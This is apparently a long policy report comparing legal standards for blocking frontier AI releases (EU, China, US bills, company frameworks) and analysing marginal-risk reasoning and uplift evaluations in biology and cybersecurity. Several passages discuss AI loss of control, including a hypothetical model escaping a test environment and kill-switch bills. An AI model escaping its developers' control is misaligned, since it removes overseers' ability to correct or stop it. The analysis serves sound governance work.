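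Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make a model much better at exploiting software without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Two models could therefore predict text equally well, as measured by perplexity, but differ greatly in their ability to hack. A limit based only on prediction would give companies a reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead. Companies could also evade the limit simply by training a model to predict ordinary text badly while keeping its useful skills.

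These objections are strong against a government using perplexity as a ground for blocking a model, but weaker against companies using it as one of several warning signs that a new model is much more capable than the last. A fall in perplexity might show that a model is more capable in general, but officials would still have to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

### Estimated risk

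Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A government that uses a risk standard can consider safeguards, who uses the model and how it is released, all of which compute and capability thresholds leave out. It can also treat a rare disaster as seriously as a frequent smaller harm if the expected losses are equal.

SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, contained a similar prohibition. Both bills required the developer to judge the risk, and neither required an official's approval before release. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction.

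American accident law has long used the word "unreasonable". In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting harm. A one-in-a-thousand risk may then be unreasonable if another week of testing would remove it, but reasonable if the only way to remove it is to abandon a valuable medicine. The word lets a court weigh the circumstances, but a developer cannot know in advance which probability is too high.

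The FRONTIER Act comes closest to writing the calculation into law. Independent auditors would judge whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Failing this test would not by itself stop a release. The auditor would recommend corrections, and would refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has penalties for refusing an assessment or misreporting the response to one, but none for failing the test.

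Under Anthropic's June framework, government could stop or discourage a release if the model carried a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Amodei compares this to aviation regulation and writes of "unacceptable risks". Neither phrase comes with a numerical threshold. Most people would surely consider a 2 per cent chance of a thousand deaths significant, but an official and a developer could disagree in good faith about a one in 10,000 chance.

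Senate negotiators considered a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), but the company would initially decide what is reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to that kind of arrangement in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for binding government standards, arguing that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to write their own rules.

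### Imminence

An imminence standard is based on how soon the harm will come. It suits emergency powers because officials should usually wait for a hearing or a new law if they can. It also limits how far a government can use distant and speculative dangers to justify controlling a company.

But some harms take a long time to develop. A model might help a group design a virus in an afternoon, and the group might then spend a year in a laboratory making it. The attack would not be imminent in the ordinary sense on the day of the model's release, although that might be the last day on which a ban could prevent it. The FRONTIER Act's loose definition of "imminent" partly avoids this problem, since a Secretary could argue that the risk becomes present as soon as the group can use the model. The developer would reply that this makes every serious risk imminent, so the word adds no further requirement.

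Anthropic's position on imminence appears to have changed. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. A company spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. But the summary of that framework sets the threshold at a "significant" risk, does not mention imminence, and also lists automated research as a source of danger.

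Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second criticism is plausible if the draft would displace other powers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop a model. But anyone who thinks the June order was an abuse would see this as an advantage.

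The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) appears to let the government step in even later. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident. TechRepublic's examples of such incidents are a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If the bill covers only incidents like these, it is a means of stopping a disaster already under way, and it might not apply to a terrorist's deliberate use of a model that follows instructions.

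The sponsors describe a broader power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which would include one that has not yet hurt anybody. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. A company that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

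### The wording and status of the main texts

The EU has the clearest power now in force over general-purpose models. Article 93 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It also allows the Commission to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no separate level of danger for this harsher request, only the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

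In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before releasing a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets measurable criteria for much of this assessment. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The forbidden questions cover risks ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. The standard mostly measures whether a model produces forbidden content, so a model could pass while being very good at finding software flaws.

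No American law in force sets a level of danger at which the government may block a model. New York's RAISE Act originally banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of a California transparency law, and the amendments removed the ban. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

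Congress has produced many bills but no statute. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

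The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Models covered | Standard for stopping a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | General-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Necessary and appropriate" | In force; powers apply since August 2026 |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Public services able to influence opinion | Failure to pass a security assessment | In force since August 2023 |
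| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Mainly models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Signed, but amendments removed this ban |
| Executive Order 14409 | High score on a classified cyber test | None | In force; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Above 10²⁶ operations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committee; Rep. Trahan has since issued a revised version |
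| Senate negotiators' draft | The most capable models | Model judged unsafe | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By company revenue and training cost | Covered incident, such as loss of control | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Failure to meet government standards; emergency power for "serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
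| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| Anthropic's June framework | Above 10²⁵ operations, large companies only | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Company proposal |

The emergency wording for the SAFE AI Act comes from Rep. Sara Jacobs's statement in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. They also report that Rep. Obernolte, who introduced the July FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

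### One model under four standards

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to release it to the public. Training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $120 million at cloud prices. The company earns $2 billion a year from earlier models that cost about as much to train. Heron scores above the government's threshold on the classified cyber test. Independent evaluators estimate that releasing it would add half a percentage point to the chance of a man-made epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people in the next two years. No harm has occurred so far, and most of the added risk falls in the second year because attackers would need time for laboratory work.

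Heron is a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 because of its cyber score. Its biological estimate does not affect whether the order covers it. The company may let the government examine Heron for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, but the order does not let the government refuse the release.

The **FRONTIER Act** would not apply because Heron used only half the computing that the bill requires. The Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order even if the evaluators had put the added risk at 50 per cent.

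The **AI Kill Switch Act** would probably cover the company because of its revenue and training costs, and the company would have to be able to shut Heron down. According to TechRepublic, Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident, and there has not been one. The sponsors' description suggests that Homeland Security might be able to order one now, because Heron can cause catastrophic harm.

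**Anthropic's June framework** would cover Heron and let the government block its release if an added risk of half a percentage point is "significant". That risk amounts to at least five expected deaths, and far more if the epidemic spread widely. An official could reasonably call that significant, but the company could answer that society accepts many products with a higher expected death toll.

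Now suppose the company gives Heron another 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to improve its customer service. The FRONTIER Act counts later training towards the total, so Heron becomes a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could now act after finding the biological risk both material and imminent, even though the evaluators find Heron no more dangerous than before.

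The results would be reversed if Heron broke out of a test environment and hurt nobody. Homeland Security could then have grounds for a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the escape within 72 hours, but the Secretary could not suspend the model without finding an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, likewise says that the government would learn of many incidents that involve no harm but could act only on large ones.

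### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The evaluators' estimate of half a percentage point is the weakest part of the example. No AI model has caused a man-made epidemic, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Critics of risk standards argue that such a number is only a guess made to look like a measurement, and that an official who wants to block a model can always find an expert whose guess is high.

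Amodei takes a version of this objection seriously in his essay. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Because of these problems, Anthropic at first favoured transparency rules over stricter ones, and in 2025 supported transparency laws in California and New York. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and his main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. That is good evidence of cyber risk, but on biology he writes only that he believes the risks "may soon follow". The case for a power to block models is therefore stronger for cyber harms than for biological ones.

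One reply to the critics is to divide the estimate into parts that people can examine separately. For example, if 20 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and a model adds 0.2 percentage points to each group's chance of success, the model would add 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. Intelligence agencies may know something about the number of groups, and experiments can test how much a model helps.

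The result is still very uncertain. If each of the two figures could be five times too high or too low, the result ranges from 0.0016 to 1 extra attack a year. The chance of at least one extra attack in a year is then between about 0.16 per cent and 63 per cent.

Such a wide range is useful for some decisions but not others. If the loss from a dangerous release is 99 times the loss from a mistaken block, the required probability is 1 per cent, and the range does not settle the matter. If the loss is 10,000 times as large, the required probability falls to about 0.01 per cent, and even the lowest estimate is well above that. The critics are therefore right about many middle cases, but not about the extremes. In a middle case, a short delay for more testing is easier to justify than an indefinite ban, because the delay does less harm and the testing might narrow the range.

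Officials have to judge how much danger is acceptable even if they don't use numbers. An official who allows a model's release has in effect decided that the danger is low enough, and one who picks a passing score on a hacking test has decided how much hacking ability is too much. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people see which assumption to dispute. The FRONTIER Act would require some of this. Before the Secretary makes a finding, officials would have to assess the model's danger using the Secretary's published methods, if there are any. Provisional orders, which can last up to 45 days, would be exempt.

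## What a model adds to what attackers already have

The half a percentage point in the Heron example is a difference between two risks: the chance of a man-made epidemic if the company releases Heron, and the chance if it does not. Marginal uplift, expressed as a risk, is always a difference of this kind:

marginal uplift = (risk with the baseline and the new model) − (risk with the baseline alone)

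Researchers usually call the risk that a new model adds marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk once people have the model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that marginal risk is generally easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how often to expect them. Evaluators can test whether volunteers do better on a task with a model than without it, even if they don't know how many people will attempt an attack.

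*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to make the comparison. Analysts first estimate each part of an attack as it would go without language models, using past incidents, historical frequencies and expert opinion. They then estimate how much risk the models add. This method suits hacking and weapons, which existed before AI. It suits loss of control less well, because there is no risk of an AI system escaping in a world without AI, so the whole risk counts as marginal.

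### How the baseline changes the answer

In an invented case, criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down hospital computers and demand a ransom. With a new model, 10 per cent of the attempts would succeed, whatever other tools the criminals have. Each row of the table adds another kind of tool to the baseline.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Added by the new model | Extra successful attacks a year |
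|---|---|---|---|
| Books and web search | 2% | 8 points | 16 |
| Also specialist hacking software | 5% | 5 points | 10 |
| Also existing closed models | 6% | 4 points | 8 |
| Also existing open-weight models | 9% | 1 point | 2 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but an official might block it if it is counted as causing 16 attacks and allow it if it is counted as causing two. The last row is the most relevant to a decision about this one model, because criminals would keep all the other tools if the government blocked it. The second row is more relevant to a legislature that wants to know how much AI as a whole has helped criminals, because that row's baseline includes every tool except AI models.

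Closed models are the hardest tools to place in a baseline, because their developers can withdraw them and a government may be able to order the withdrawal. Officials considering action against several closed models at once should not treat each one as a permanent reason to allow the others. When they include a closed model in the baseline, they also have to account for how well its safeguards work in practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer.

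The table also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the new model made hacking so easy that criminals made 300 attempts a year, 30 would succeed. With the open-weight baseline, 18 of the original 200 would have succeeded, so the model would add 12 successful attacks rather than two. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

A baseline includes defences as well as weapons, so the same model adds less risk if hospitals have already repaired the flaws it can find. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab therefore asks, before it publishes a model's weights, whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

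Developers do not agree on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies used these baselines inconsistently. Two companies could therefore report the same marginal risk even if one company's model is much more dangerous. OpenAI did state its comparison when it studied the risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compares versions of the model trained for harmful tasks with both open-weight and closed models.

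### Why only the added harm should count

The argument for judging a model by its marginal uplift has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm that a ban prevents is what justifies it.
2. A ban does not prevent harm that people could do anyway.
3. Only the harm that the model adds can therefore justify banning it.

Someone might reject the first premise because a ban can have other purposes, such as deterring reckless developers or preserving a rule that will matter more for the next model. These purposes still concern preventing harm, though later and from other models. A supporter of the argument can accept them and ask for evidence that a ban would have those effects.

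The second premise has a more serious fault. Harm that people *could* do anyway is not the same as harm that they *would* do anyway. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if weakening one model's protections is to leave the risk of misuse unchanged when a similar, poorly protected model is already available:

- **Attackers know about the other model.** They may use a famous model because they have never heard that an obscure one would help them more.
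- **They can switch to it easily.** Running an open-weight model takes equipment and skill that using a chatbot does not.
- **They gain nothing from having both.** One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Anyone who finds a substitute must therefore also show that attackers would use it. The argument is much stronger if the second premise refers to harm that people would do anyway, but it then requires more evidence.

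Accidents need separate treatment because each model can cause its own. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post objects to the idea that other people's dangerous work makes one's own acceptable. The analogy is a good answer to people who cite a rival's existence without calculating anything, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse the laboratory either. One such laboratory has about an 11 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within a year. Two independent ones have about a 21 per cent chance between them, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. The same is true of two models that might each escape their developers' control.

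### How the idea entered AI policy

Other industries compared new risks with existing ones long before AI developers did. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That comparison works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one, but a new AI model usually adds to the tools attackers already have.

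Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea to prominence in the debate over open-weight models in February 2024. Their 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models. They proposed six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
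2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applies the steps to two kinds of misuse and reaches opposite conclusions. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and its authors knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. This rating assumes that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. It also concerns the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

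They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person and then share the adapted model with people who had no editing skills. Victims had already suffered harm. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was generally not feasible.

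Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough by themselves to show an increased risk. They did not offer the framework as a complete method for deciding on releases. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. A government that used only this framework could find that a model adds some risk and still not know whether to block it.

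The US Commerce Department used marginal risk a few months later in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. The report, published by the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, compared the specific risks and benefits of open-weight models with those of other models and existing technology. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them at that time.

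NTIA's report called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and did not claim to have measured the marginal risk and found it small. It proposed that the government collect evidence, assess it, and restrict access to models if necessary. Officials would also track how long open models took to match the abilities of leading closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the report. That delay affects the baseline because a closed model that adds a great deal today may add almost nothing once an equally capable open one is available.

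### Small additions that accumulate

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1.0 per cent a year, and that a government blocks any model that would add more than 0.5 percentage points. Five developers release models one after another, and each adds 0.3 points. Officials compare each model with the world as it stands on the day of its release:

| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after | Decision |
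|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 1.3% | Allow |
| Second | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 1.6% | Allow |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.3 points | 1.9% | Allow |
| Fourth | 1.9% | 0.3 points | 2.2% | Allow |
| Fifth | 2.2% | 0.3 points | 2.5% | Allow |

The officials apply their rule correctly every time, yet the annual risk rises from 1.0 to 2.5 per cent. The chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from a little under 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. The officials would have blocked a single model that added all 1.5 percentage points. A developer could therefore pass the test by dividing a large advance into several small releases.

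Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) links it to companies' lack of a shared baseline. Since each developer assesses its own model, perhaps nobody is adding up the total.

The example assumes that every release adds 0.3 points. A fifth model that only duplicated the fourth might add almost nothing, and defenders could lower the risk between releases. Risk therefore does not always accumulate, but a rule based only on the latest addition would miss it when it does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm an open-weight model will eventually enable, because users may later retrain it and weaken its protections. The framework therefore proposes triggers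 for further evaluations.

### Three baselines that mislead

If the baseline includes a model that should never have been released, a similar model can look acceptable. Suppose a careless company releases a model that adds 2 percentage points to the annual risk, and a rival then wants to release one almost as capable. Measured against a baseline that includes the first model, the rival's adds only 0.1 points. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

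The right response depends on whether anyone can undo the careless company's release. If the company published its model's weights, blocking the rival's release would prevent only the additional 0.1 points, even if that seems unfair. If the company's model is closed, the government may be able to recall it, and should consider doing so before using it as a reason to approve another.

Public information may be useless to somebody without years of training, which could cause disputes over the FRONTIER Act's exclusion for publicly accessible information. If a model turned a public research paper into instructions a beginner could follow, the developer might say the information was already accessible, while an official could reply that the instructions were not.

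A better calculation estimates the uplift separately for each group of potential attackers:

extra attacks = sum over groups of (number of attempts × increase in the chance of success)

Suppose experts make 100 attempts a year and beginners make 5,000. A model that raises the experts' success rate from 30 to 32 per cent and the beginners' from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds two successful attacks by experts and 45 by beginners. An evaluator who tested only experts would conclude that the model made little difference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, and another for helping well-resourced teams develop new ones.

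Two companies plan to release nearly identical models in the same week. Either model alone would raise the annual risk from 1.0 to 3.0 per cent, and the two together would raise it to 3.1 per cent. If officials assess each model on the assumption that the other will be released, they find that each adds only 0.1 percentage points. Both models are therefore allowed under the limit of 0.5 points, although together they add 2.1 points.

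*Marginal risk is BS* makes a similar point in a reply to a commenter, who had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. In the reply's example, three developers are each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2 per cent, and stopping a single developer lowers it only to 96 per cent. Each developer's marginal risk is then 3.2 percentage points, about 31 times lower than the total. By this measure, a developer looks safer when the others are more dangerous.

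Courts have met this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold each mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together. Courts decide liability after an injury, while a regulator imposes a ban in advance, but both must choose whether to judge companies separately or together.

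### Proposed repairs

One fix is to compare every model with the world at a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this a static historical standard. If the officials in the accumulation example had kept comparing against the original 1.0 per cent, they would have allowed the first model but blocked the second, because the second would have brought the total increase to 0.6 points. Anthropic uses a fixed date for one threshold, asking whether a model could replace specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise need to recruit, for example "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

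With a fixed date, earlier increases in risk still count, but the comparison becomes less useful for deciding whether to block a particular model. Once a dangerous open-weight model is available to everyone, a weaker model may fail the test even though blocking it would prevent nothing. Someone must also choose the date, and developers will prefer a recent one. The comparison may become difficult to run because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, companies regularly retire closed models. Evaluators in 2030 may be unable to test people with tools from 2023.

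Another fix is to cap total risk. With a cap of 2 per cent, the officials would have allowed three releases and then stopped, with the total at 1.9 per cent. Unlike a fixed date, a cap leaves room for new models if better defences reduce the risk. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose categories of expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. Officials would also need a common unit to add up the risks of different companies' models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) restates the companies' cyber thresholds as additional expected harm per year.

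A cap requires officials to estimate the total, which is harder than estimating a difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses its own illustrative estimates, not measurements. Companies have given regulators little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. A cap also favours whoever releases first. The fourth model in the example might be far more useful to hospitals than the first three, but those three would already have used up the allowance.

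Officials could also review similar models together. They would see that the two models due in the same week add 2.1 points between them, and could block both, or allow the one with better safeguards and make the other wait. This addresses the problem of rivals, but competing companies would have to submit their models at about the same time. A company that finished early would have to wait for a slower one, and a foreign developer might not take part at all. Officials would also have to decide which models are similar enough to review together. Some cooperation is possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models.

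Even with these repairs, officials need marginal uplift to predict what blocking a particular model would achieve. They also need total uplift to judge whether the situation is acceptable. If the total is too high but each model adds little, blocking one model would achieve little, so the government needs a policy that covers the whole group or improves defences.

### What companies may do when a rival has already released

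Developers use marginal risk to decide on their own safeguards. In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker protections, one company's strict safeguards no longer make the world much safer. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

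The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one of the most explicit clauses. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

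The last condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards. If the rival blocks 10 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95 per cent to 20 per cent and still be more protective. The main remaining limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability.

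Anthropic's clause has changed more. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, but writes of the stricter industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

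Under the new policy, if Anthropic believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

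Some of the new commitments become stricter depending on what rivals do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better to be honest about these limits than to retain promises that the company would not keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

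Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a narrower clause about protecting model weights from theft. Williams and colleagues quote it as allowing weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* interprets the framework more broadly, as allowing the company to justify releasing a model by comparison with competitors.

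Meta has moved away from the strictest form of the comparison. Under its February 2025 framework, a model counted as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could both fall outside that definition, because each would make the other unnecessary. The test in Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and both models could meet it.

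All of these clauses require a company to know a good deal about its rivals' models, and companies have trouble assessing even their own. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model needed them. A rival may keep its safeguards secret or exaggerate what its model can do, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to believe whatever would let it relax its own safeguards.

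A government should also give these arguments less weight than a company does. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company usually cannot stop its rivals, so the risks they pose may well be unavoidable to it. A government with authority over several developers can sometimes restrain them all. Then the risk from each is avoidable, and no developer can justify its own by pointing to the others.

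## How uplift has been measured in biology and cybersecurity

To measure uplift directly, evaluators need two similar groups of people to attempt the same task, one with the new model and one with only the baseline tools. Few tests of AI models work this way, because recruiting and supervising people is slow and expensive. More often, evaluators test the model alone or ask experts to rate its help. A regulator then has to judge from those results how much the model would help an attacker.

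### Kinds of test

| Test | What evaluators do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Ask the model questions with known answers | Whether a person could get the answers out of the model and use them |
| Trial on written or computer tasks | Compare people working with and without the model | Physical skill, equipment and materials |
| Laboratory trial | Make the same comparison on hands-on work | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |
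| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to seek dangerous help from the model and rate it | Usually, a comparison group |
| Simulated network | Let the model attack computers set up for the purpose | Often, active defenders and the cost of setting off an alarm |
| Search for real flaws | Have the model examine software that people use | What other tools would have found with the same effort |

Only the two kinds of trial measure uplift. If participants are randomly assigned access to the model, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model rather than a difference in talent. The other tests measure the model's abilities or experts' opinions of them. A model may be able to give an answer that no beginner manages to get from it, and it can also help someone who would never have thought to ask the benchmark's questions.

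### Biology questions and written tasks

OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published an early trial in 2024. Participants looked up information or wrote plans with or without a language model, but did no laboratory work. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that would rarely arise by chance if the model had no effect. Both trials used models far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence about current risk.

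Models have since overtaken experts on many written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory problems, some with images. Experts average 22 per cent on the version Anthropic uses. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent, according to its system card, the document on testing that Anthropic released with the model in June 2026.

Such scores depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In September Anthropic updated its version of the virology test and rescored two older models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 per cent to 55, and Mythos 5 rose from 56 per cent to 59. A rule that blocked any model above 57 per cent would have blocked only Opus 5 under the old method and only Mythos 5 under the new one.

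A trial can show whether people benefit from a model's knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with access to several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, or with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each under a single condition.

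Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also attempted four sets of tasks without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

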